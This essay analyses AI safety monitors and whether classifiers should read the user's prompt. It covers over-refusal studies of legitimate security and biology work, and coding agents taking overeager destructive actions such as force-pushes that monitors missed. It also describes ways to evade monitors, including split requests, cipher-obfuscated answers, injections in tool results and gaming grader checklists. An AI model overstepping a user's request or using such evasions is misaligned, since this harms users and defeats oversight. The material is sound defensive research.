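If an AI system gave only answers that would be acceptable whoever asked, an output-only classifier would lose little by not seeing the prompt, but legitimate experts would get less detail than they need. Yuan and colleagues trained AI systems, not monitors, and their method uses the prompt. Both reward graders read it, and the policy requires the model to refuse a user who states a harmful intent, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

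A monitor could use the prompt in the same one-sided way, counting a stated wish to hurt someone against the user but ignoring a stated good purpose. Users would then gain nothing by lying about a good purpose. The monitor would still catch careless attackers, but it would also flag some novelists by mistake.

### When a general answer is still dangerous

Safe-completions depend on the idea that an answer becomes safe when it is general enough. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that this is often false. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models. One of the 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the answers, including its own.

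When models answered an ambiguous prompt in general terms but stayed on its topic, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, 19% were unsafe. A general answer can leave out the steps and still identify which weakness to exploit. However, the models chose how to answer and may have kept to generalities on the riskiest prompts, so these figures don't prove that generality made the answers less safe.

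The wording of the prompt also mattered. Uppaal and colleagues tried five wordings of each ambiguous prompt, and in a quarter of cases a model gave safe answers to some and unsafe answers to others. An output-only classifier has an advantage here because it evaluates what the AI system wrote. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, often gave an unsafe answer but, when given only the prompt again, correctly classified it as calling for a limited answer or a refusal. A second check could catch such mistakes.

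Even people find the output hard to judge. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, an annotator's rating of an answer to an ambiguous prompt differed from the other annotators' average by 0.56, about twice as much as for benign or malicious prompts. The automatic grader's ratings of these answers differed from the human average by 0.78, so the percentages above are approximate.

### The case for context

People judge the same request differently when they know the situation. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs 450 harmful-looking requests with two contexts each, one meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe. It describes the contexts using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations.

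Sun and colleagues found that context substantially affected these judgments, with a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. With roughly 19,000 judgments, even a modest effect could yield a probability that low, so it doesn't measure how much context mattered.

Seven language models judged the same combinations. Their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people especially in the safe contexts, where the models were often too strict. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

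The crowd workers in CASE-Bench could treat each context as fact because the researchers supplied it, whereas a deployed monitor must rely on what the user claims. CASE-Bench therefore shows that true context is valuable, but a monitor can get that value from a prompt only if it can tell true claims from false ones.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied users who were authorised to do what they asked for help with. Their 2,390 prompts came from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

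The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as those saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request was sensitive, which could explain the gap. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Retrying only the refused prompts can only lower the rate, so some of that fall may be due to chance.

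Prompts that combined authorisation with words such as "exploit" or "payload" had the highest refusal rate, at 50%. The other percentages imply that there were only about ten of these prompts, so this rate is unreliable.

Campbell and colleagues regard the pattern as a failure to understand authorisation. But treating the claim as suspicious can be reasonable. When a user makes a claim, the odds that the user is malicious should change by this factor:

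share of malicious users who make the claim ÷ share of harmless users who make it

The published rates imply that only about 6% of the students' prompts mentioned authorisation. If 30% of attackers' prompts did, a claim of authorisation would make the odds of an attack five times as high. Honest users who explain themselves would then face more refusals than those who don't. Once attackers learned this, they would leave the claim out, and it would lose most of its value as evidence.

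### Errors in biology and cybersecurity

An outsider judging how much a safeguard hinders legitimate researchers would want to know its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its false positive rate on their work. They would also want to know its recall (the share of harmful items it catches) to judge how well it protects everyone else. The available evidence mostly measures things other than these three rates.

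In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. The prompts came in groups of three that shared a task but differed in target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Refusing more often didn't make a model better at distinguishing the targets. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest Youden's J, 0.79 where 1 is perfect. Youden's J is the share of risky items caught minus the false positive rate.

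Some of these refusals probably came from safeguards around the model. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's service fell into one category and looked like a few standard templates. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that they came from the service more than from the model's own reasoning. The test can't fully separate the two, so the refusal rates aren't error rates for a monitor.

It is also unclear which refusals were mistakes. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so even the riskiest prompts in the set could come from legitimate research. Whether to answer depends on who is asking, which couldn't be determined from the prompts.

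Weidener and colleagues also tested four alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) on 36 of the research prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models, but by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the three other models they tested. Any customer with direct access to a model can write these instructions, so a safeguard that becomes weaker in response to them relies on context that is easy to fake.

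Companies that run these safeguards have published changes in how often they intervene. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Classifiers screened for risky requests and harmful outputs, and a less capable model, Opus 5, handled whatever they flagged. Anthropic accepted many false positives because malicious users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research and one successful misuse could be catastrophic.

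In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. This mostly helped people with health questions or biology homework. Professional biologists gained much less because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

A percentage reduction doesn't give the remaining error rate unless we know the starting rate. If the old classifier flagged 40% of harmless health questions, an 85% cut would leave 6%, but if it flagged 90%, the same cut would leave 13.5%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but that check doesn't give a recall figure.

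Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities. An operator can reduce flags by permitting a whole category of work, even if the classifier gets no better at judging the rest.

The share of all sessions affected can also mislead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. If 2% of sessions involved professional biology and the safeguard intervened in every one, it would affect well under 5% of all sessions, but the model would be almost useless to biologists.

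There is less evidence about missed harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that safeguards did little to stop novices from using language models for dual-use biology tasks on a computer, and that the models often raised novices' performance to expert level. It is uncertain how far this carries over to laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 5.2% of novices with access to language models completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. That trial used models no more capable than GPT-5, however, and Anthropic's assessments of the newer Fable 5 found it could give a malicious user substantial help.

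### Topic filters and reasoning monitors

For cybersecurity, OpenAI uses a two-stage system like the one described earlier for biology and self-harm. The fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the reasoning model, which is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies the AI system's response as low-risk dual-use help, high-risk dual-use help or a harmful action such as writing working malware. That classification determines whether the user can see the response.

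OpenAI says the system covers both prompts and generated answers, and that the second monitor classifies the response, but it doesn't specify whether that monitor also reads the prompt. Without the prompt, the monitor will have trouble classifying answers like "double the amount in step three", but a cover story in the prompt could mislead it.

The first monitor, the topic filter, is harder to mislead with a cover story. A request to break into a server concerns cybersecurity whether the user claims to be a criminal or a security tester. The attacker has to hide the subject instead, for example by getting the answer in a cipher. If the topic filter then misses the subject, the reasoning monitor never runs. Letting the topic filter read the prompt may help, since the prompt may contain the key to the cipher.

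Suppose the topic filter sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the reasoning monitor, which catches 90% of those. Together they catch about 88%. Improving the reasoning monitor can't recover the 2% that the filter misses, so the operator has a reason to make the filter very sensitive and accept its false positives, which do little harm.

The system card's cyber safety scores measure the AI system itself, not these monitors. GPT-5.4's score of 97.8% on difficult examples from real traffic, for instance, is the share of cases in which the system followed the policy.

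### Verified access

A company can also check who its users are before a conversation starts. The monitor can then use a verified identity, rather than a user's claim in a prompt, without reading anything the user wrote.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The November release continues this approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, flagged cybersecurity queries normally go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Security teams can apply to a verification programme for stronger cyber capabilities, including those of Mythos 5.2, and a separate programme covers life scientists.

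OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for businesses and other legitimate users who need help with high-risk dual-use tasks. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

Verification can justify different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose an operator considers a missed attack 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. By the earlier rule, the operator should block an answer once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 unverified users who ask for a certain software analysis is malicious, the operator should block the answer for all of them. If only 1 in 100,000 verified users who ask for it is malicious, the operator should let verified users have it.

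An output-only classifier could apply this rule with a different threshold for each type of account. The operator would get some of the benefit of knowing who is asking without exposing the monitor to injections in the prompt. Getting verified is also harder than claiming to be a security engineer.

But a verified scientist can have a bad purpose, and a thief can use a scientist's account. Programmes can limit the damage by relaxing safeguards only where a user's work requires it, as Anthropic's life-sciences programme does. A planted web page could also hijack a verified user's agent, which might have more dangerous capabilities than an ordinary user's agent.

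Legitimate users outside the programmes still face the general safeguards. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, with plans to expand access. A student or a small foreign laboratory may have a good reason to ask a dual-use question but no quick way to prove it.

Knowing who the user is also does not reveal what an answer means. If an answer refers to a chemical as "the second one," a classifier needs the prompt to work out which chemical that is, whether a student or a professor asked.

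Verification also gives incomplete protection against users who split a dangerous question across conversations, the problem Glukhov and colleagues raised. Linking conversations to an account can help. OpenAI counts flags on each account, and enough of them can lead to closer analysis, human review or a ban. Business customers can attach an identifier for each of their users, so one person's behaviour doesn't count against everybody on the service. But counting flags misses questions that look harmless one by one. A monitor would need to compare the conversations themselves to catch those.

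Anthropic normally keeps Fable traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could allow such comparisons over that period. It is also developing a system that keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated checks on prompts and responses there. By default, the customer does any human review. This arrangement protects confidential research, but an employee's misuse may then be reviewed by colleagues who have an interest in keeping it quiet.

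A user can avoid these checks by spreading questions over several accounts or companies. Verification makes it harder to open many accounts with access to the restricted models, but some of the questions may be harmless enough to ask from an ordinary account. A company that links every conversation on its own service still can't see what the same person asks a competitor.

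## Red-teaming of classifiers with and without the prompt

Anthropic has tested its monitors harder on weapons than on any other dual-use subject. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure how well it holds. Anthropic has paid outsiders to red-team both its 2025 pair of input and output-only classifiers and the exchange classifier that replaced them in 2026. The red-teamers sent about 921,000 queries and found 15 serious weaknesses, 13 of them in the older design.

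### How each system reads a streamed answer

In the 2025 system, the input classifier checks the prompt first and can block it. If the prompt passes, the answer starts streaming, and after every token the output-only classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The stream stops if the estimate crosses a threshold.

The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen, so the classifier has to react early. Sharma and colleagues found that in 117 of 10,000 answers to jailbreaks about chemical weapons, or about 1.2%, the part before the cut-off was already harmful. The classifier also depends on the software around it. In an earlier red-teaming exercise, one participant seemed to have broken the whole system, until the researchers found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

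The exchange classifier of 2026 also begins by judging the prompt alone. It then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the AI system writes it, together with the prompt. Rereading the prompt for every batch would take a lot of computation, because prompts are usually much longer than answers. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot service, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600. The classifier therefore stores its computations on the prompt and reuses them for each batch.

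Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they kept running it through the answer instead of training a special model. In effect, this replaced the output-only classifier with one that had already processed the prompt.

### The two weaknesses that prompted the change

Further testing of the 2025 design revealed two kinds of attack. In a split request, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer, mostly innocent prompt so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it. Output obfuscation, described earlier, hides harmful answers from the output-only classifier.

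Cunningham and colleagues expected an exchange classifier to do better against both split requests and disguised answers. A split request often becomes recognisable once the AI system starts to answer it, and a disguised answer is easier to understand alongside the prompt that set up the disguise. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research for general readers, attributes part of the weakness to judging the prompt and the answer separately when the attack works by linking them.

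However, Cunningham and colleagues note that many forms of obfuscation can be recognised without the prompt. A better output-only classifier could catch those, so not every obfuscated answer that got past the old system is evidence for showing the monitor the prompt.

Disguise also makes the AI system less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that combined split requests with obfuscation. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

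Neither attack used obfuscation that can only be decoded with the prompt, so these figures don't measure how much that kind would degrade the model's answers. It could degrade them more, because the model has to keep track of a private code, or less, if the code changes only a few words. Cunningham and colleagues regard the gap between 32% and 49% as a warning, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answers even less.

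### The red-teaming results

The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

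The measure ignores attacks that extract one or two answers because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may fail at any of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Over ten steps, a novice with full detail throughout has a 60% chance of success. If each step has a 60% chance of yielding full detail and a 40% chance of yielding half, the chance of success falls to about 7%. These probabilities are rough assumptions, and real steps aren't independent, but the example shows why an attack has to work on nearly every question to be of much use.

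Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. These were the results:

| | Input classifier and output-only classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that got harmful answers to all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
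| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computing cost, relative to the older system | 100% | 150% |

By these figures, the exchange classifier was about 2.1 times as hard to break and refused about half as many ordinary queries, but used 50% more computation.

Setting thresholds so that both systems refused the same share of WildChat did not make them refuse the same share of Anthropic's own traffic. If the exchange classifier's threshold had been lowered until it also refused 0.073% of that traffic, it might have caught more attacks. But each rate on Anthropic's traffic comes from the first week after that system's launch, so the traffic differed too.

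Anthropic reports that its newest system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries, based on a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is an older figure for the paired design and can make the improvement look larger than it was. It comes from Sharma and colleagues, who measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Compared with the 0.073% for a later implementation of the same design, the reduction is about 32%. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore happened within the paired design and can't be due to reading the prompt and answer together.

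In the 2025 exercise, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading checklist. Some reworded questions until they were nearly innocent, and others got answers so long that they met many criteria. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied. If the same happened in the later comparison, some of the 15 vulnerabilities were grading failures, and no classifier should have blocked those answers, with or without the prompt.

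### Could the difference be chance?

Fifteen events are very few for comparing two rates. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each vulnerability had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. On average, 3.7 of the 15 would do so. The actual number was two, and the probability of two or fewer is:

- none: 0.7546¹⁵ ≈ 0.015
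- one: 15 × 0.2454 × 0.7546¹⁴ ≈ 0.071
- two: 105 × 0.2454² × 0.7546¹³ ≈ 0.163
- total ≈ 0.25

Two equally strong systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The test was unlikely to settle which system was stronger. If the red-teamers had found only one vulnerability in the exchange classifier and 14 in the older system, the probability would still have been about 0.09. The result would have met the usual 5% significance threshold only if they had found none in the exchange classifier.

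The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate of vulnerabilities runs from about one-twentieth to about twice the older system's rate. The data are therefore consistent with either a very large benefit from reading the texts together or moderate harm.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the vulnerabilities as independent. A red-teamer who finds one good strategy can often turn it into several, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from far fewer separate ideas. The older system also received three times as many queries, so its attackers had more time to build on what had worked.

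The discovery times add little evidence, because the 100 hours is the time for a single attack, the 27 hours is an average over four attacks, and the red-teamers reported the hours themselves.

At these rates, a tester would need many more attempts to get a clear answer. If the exchange classifier really is 2.1 times as hard to break, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 46 vulnerabilities to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many would take roughly 1.7 million queries against each system, with the queries divided equally.

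### What else differed between the systems

Suppose the difference is real. It still might not come from the prompt, because Cunningham and colleagues changed more than what the classifier reads.

Anthropic built the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, and the old output-only classifier from an even smaller internal model. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. A Haiku-sized output-only classifier might therefore have closed some or all of the gap, but nobody has reported testing one against these red-teamers.

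The AI system behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because the earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. On a sample of the 2025 attacks, safety training alone lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, whereas adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. That is a fair argument, but the change of model could still have affected a twofold difference. A more capable model may be better at refusing, but also at following an attacker's complicated instructions for disguising an answer. The first effect would lower the success rate and the second would raise it, by unknown amounts.

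The older system also read the prompt, through the input classifier that Anthropic had trained to block private codes. The experiment therefore compares reading the prompt and the response separately with reading them together. A monitor that never saw the prompt would presumably do worse than the older system, but the experiment doesn't measure its performance.

The new design may also be more vulnerable to injection, because the same model reads everything and one successful injection might be enough. In the paired design, if an injection in the prompt fooled the input classifier, the output would still be checked by a classifier that had never read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 15 vulnerabilities by type of attack, so their results can't show whether this risk grew. The low total suggests that showing the classifier the whole prompt did not make it easy to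 bypass. Both systems use models trained to produce a verdict. A general-purpose model with written instructions, such as the GPT-4o classifier that failed against relayed injection, might do much worse when reading the same text.

### A test that would isolate the prompt

To measure the effect of seeing the prompt, a tester could train two classifiers from the same model on the same exchanges and labels, but remove the prompts from one classifier's training data. Both would guard the same AI system and be set to refuse equally often on the same traffic. The tester would then randomly assign each red-teamer to attack one of the two classifiers. Both groups would get the same questions, rewards and time, and neither would reuse the other's attacks.

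A third group could attack a system that pairs the output-only classifier with an input classifier of the same size. Comparing this system with the exchange classifier would show how much it helps to read the prompt and output together, and comparing it with the output-only classifier would show how much it helps to read the prompt at all. Anthropic's experiment comes closest to the first comparison.

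Part of the test would take little work, because Cunningham and colleagues already have about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers whose work they never used for training. They ran several classifiers on this collection, all of which read the whole exchange. Running an output-only classifier of the same size on the same answers would show how many attacks it misses because it cannot see the prompt. The result would need careful interpretation, because red-teamers adapt their attacks to the classifier they are attacking, and attacks on one design may be unusually weak or strong against another.

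The cost and effort required to jailbreak an AI model vary widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

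These comparisons cover complete products, including the models' own training, so they don't show which part of a safeguard produced the results. But a tester could use the same measure on two classifiers that differ only in whether they read the prompt.

### How reading the whole exchange became cheap

The exchange classifier's extra cost was a practical reason to keep the older design, and Anthropic removed it in two steps.

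Cunningham and colleagues first put an exchange classifier about a third of the size in front of the main one. The smaller classifier reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the main classifier, which alone can cause a refusal. Together with a newer main model and faster software, this cut the cost to 28% of the older paired system's. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier.

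Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe. A probe is a very small classifier that reads activations, the long lists of numbers an AI system computes as it processes text. The system already computes these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

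The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the outputs of both. This system takes 3.5% as much computation to run as the older pair, and according to Anthropic it adds about 1% to the computation of running Claude Opus 4. It refused 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial that began in December 2025. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

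The 0.05% figure no longer reflects what users of Anthropic's strongest models experience, because Fable 5 launched with the much broader biology classifiers described earlier.

A monitor can achieve these savings without reading the whole exchange. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read only the prompt and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that passed only doubtful cases to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Gemini judging every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. An output-only classifier could also sit behind a cheap first stage, but an operator no longer has to hide the prompt to save money.

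A probe that runs while the AI system writes its answer is always affected by the prompt, because the activations for each word of the answer depend on everything before it, including the user's message. To score the answer alone, an operator would have to run it through the model a second time without the prompt, which would use up most of the compute that the probe saves.

Injection works differently on a probe because a probe has no written instructions for an attacker to override. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal activations is much harder than manipulating what it writes. But Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the probe, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

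The later systems provide a little more evidence about reading the prompt and response together. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the three systems that read whole exchanges, or 0.0081 per thousand. The same calculation as before, applied to these eight and the older system's 13, gives a probability of about 0.045 that a difference this large would arise by chance, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

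However, the larger sample also introduces more differences between the tests. The later systems used newer classifiers, and one guarded a newer AI system. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward and gave red-teamers practice questions with the grading criteria. The higher reward and practice material should have helped the red-teamers, so the lower rate is more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder. The pooled result is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's newer systems are stronger than its older one, but weaker evidence that access to the prompt is the reason.

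Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, so a low success rate among paid participants does not mean that nobody can succeed.

### Using both views at once

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an operator could run an exchange classifier and an output-only classifier side by side, so that one still works when the other fails, but they tested a simpler arrangement. No study published in 2026 appears to have tested the combination since.

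The 2025 research provides a hint that adding an output-only classifier to an exchange classifier might help. On a sample of red-teamers' attacks on the prototype, adding the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output-only classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, stopping about three quarters of the remaining successful attacks. But an exchange classifier already reads the answer, which an input classifier does not, so an output-only classifier would have less left to catch. The prototype was also so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far more than any company could accept in a product.

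The probe's scores on red-team attacks were less closely correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers did. Monitors that read an exchange in different ways can evidently make different mistakes. But here both monitors had access to the prompt, and the difference came from the probe reading activations instead of text, so the result doesn't show whether hiding the prompt from one monitor would make its mistakes more independent.

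With inputs of 19,300 tokens and answers of 600, adding a second classifier that reads only the answer would increase the text processed by only about 3% over a single exchange classifier. The higher thresholds needed to keep the pair's refusals at 0.1% of WildChat might be a larger drawback. A fair trial would give the exchange classifier alone the same refusal limit and total compute as the pair, then count the attacks that each arrangement misses.

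## Deployed agent monitors that see only part of the transcript

The designer of a chat monitor has one prompt to show or hide, but an agent's transcript contains text from several sources, so the designer has to decide which of them to hide from the monitor.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent lists the jobs and gets back a table of job numbers, owners and names. It writes that job abc123 is clearly the programmer's, then issues a command to cancel it. A monitor has to decide whether to let that command run.

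The programmer's message is the best evidence of what the agent may do, because the monitor's task is to enforce the programmer's wishes. The table came from outside, like a web page or a downloaded file, and anyone who can name a job can put text in it, including a prompt injection. The agent's own sentences are harder to classify. No attacker wrote them, but the agent may be mistaken or following an instruction it found in the table.

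In the chat tests described earlier, the user was the attacker, so the prompt was a natural place for an injection. With a coding agent, the likely attacker is a third party, and the user is usually the person a bad action would hurt most. Hiding the user's request from the monitor would therefore remove the most trustworthy text in the transcript.

### What auto mode removes

Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. By default, Claude Code had asked users to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, software makes the decision in up to three steps:

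1. It allows tools that can only read or search, along with any specific commands the user has approved in advance.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, since the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier is instructed to err towards blocking and first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the classifier rereads the same text and reasons before answering. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* describes much the same arrangement in Alibaba's coding agent.

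Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and everything the tools returned. In the cluster example, the classifier would read "cancel my job" and the command to cancel abc123, but not the table or the agent's assurance that the job belongs to the programmer.

Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something. It removes the tool results because injections enter through them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs these results. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an unknown website and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier should block the command whether or not it has read the file.

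As a result, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. The agent may have found abc123 in the table or made it up, and the job may belong to somebody else. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection. Its settings guide gives another example, in which the agent looks up whether a code repository is public but the answer doesn't reach the classifier. Anthropic tells users to state the fact themselves, in a message or in their settings.

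Another monitor does scan the tool results before the agent reads them. It adds a warning if they seem to contain an injection, but it doesn't decide whether a command may run.

Sorting text by source is difficult. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction when the work is delegated, while it can still tell that the task came from the agent and not the user. The classifier also reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, although in a shared project someone other than the user may have written them.

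Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, describes the classifier's view this way only for requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the reviewing.

### Hiding the user's request as well

Anthropic tried other views of the transcript before settling on this one. When it added the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. The retrieved documents described earlier also changed judges' verdicts, even though they contained no attack.

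When Anthropic showed the classifier only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than in any other configuration, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

This is the clearest evidence from a deployed system about hiding the user's request. Anthropic was choosing what the monitor for a single product would see, and one option differed from the final design only in leaving out the user's messages. Anthropic's comparison of classifiers for chat also changed things other than what the classifiers could see.

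Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, however, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy the classifier lost at a matched false positive rate. The overeager test set is also small, so a change of three or four verdicts could look like a real decline.

A monitor that can't see the context will probably make some errors that no threshold could fix. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which an agent tries to carry out a fixed operation, such as issuing a refund. Each scenario has two contexts that authorise the operation and two that don't. For example, a manager's delegation may be active in one context and withdrawn in another. A monitor that read only the operation would have to give the same verdict in all four contexts, so it would be wrong in two.

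The monitors in this test did receive the evidence of permission. On 160 test cases, gpt-oss-safeguard and a general model, Qwen3.5-27B, made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 authorised operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund contains no harmful content, so a content filter is unlikely to stop it. Because the evidence was always genuine, Jing and colleagues measured whether monitors can apply a permission, not whether they can detect a forged one.

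Auto mode gives the user's words a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, made Claude Code propose particular tool calls by putting an instruction in its system prompt. Auto mode blocked some of these calls, but it allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message instead. That is reasonable if the user really wrote the message, but the design depends on keeping other people's text out of it.

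### Misses and misread consent

Anthropic published error rates for the fast first check alone and for both checks together:

| Test set | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees, false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The synthetic set gives a more precise figure, but for a different and probably easier problem, because sending a password to a stranger's server is wrong after almost any request, while deleting a branch of code is often what the user wanted.

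The second check removes about 95% of the false positives but nearly triples the misses on real actions. It runs only on actions that the first check flagged, so it must have let through about six in ten of the actions that the full system missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

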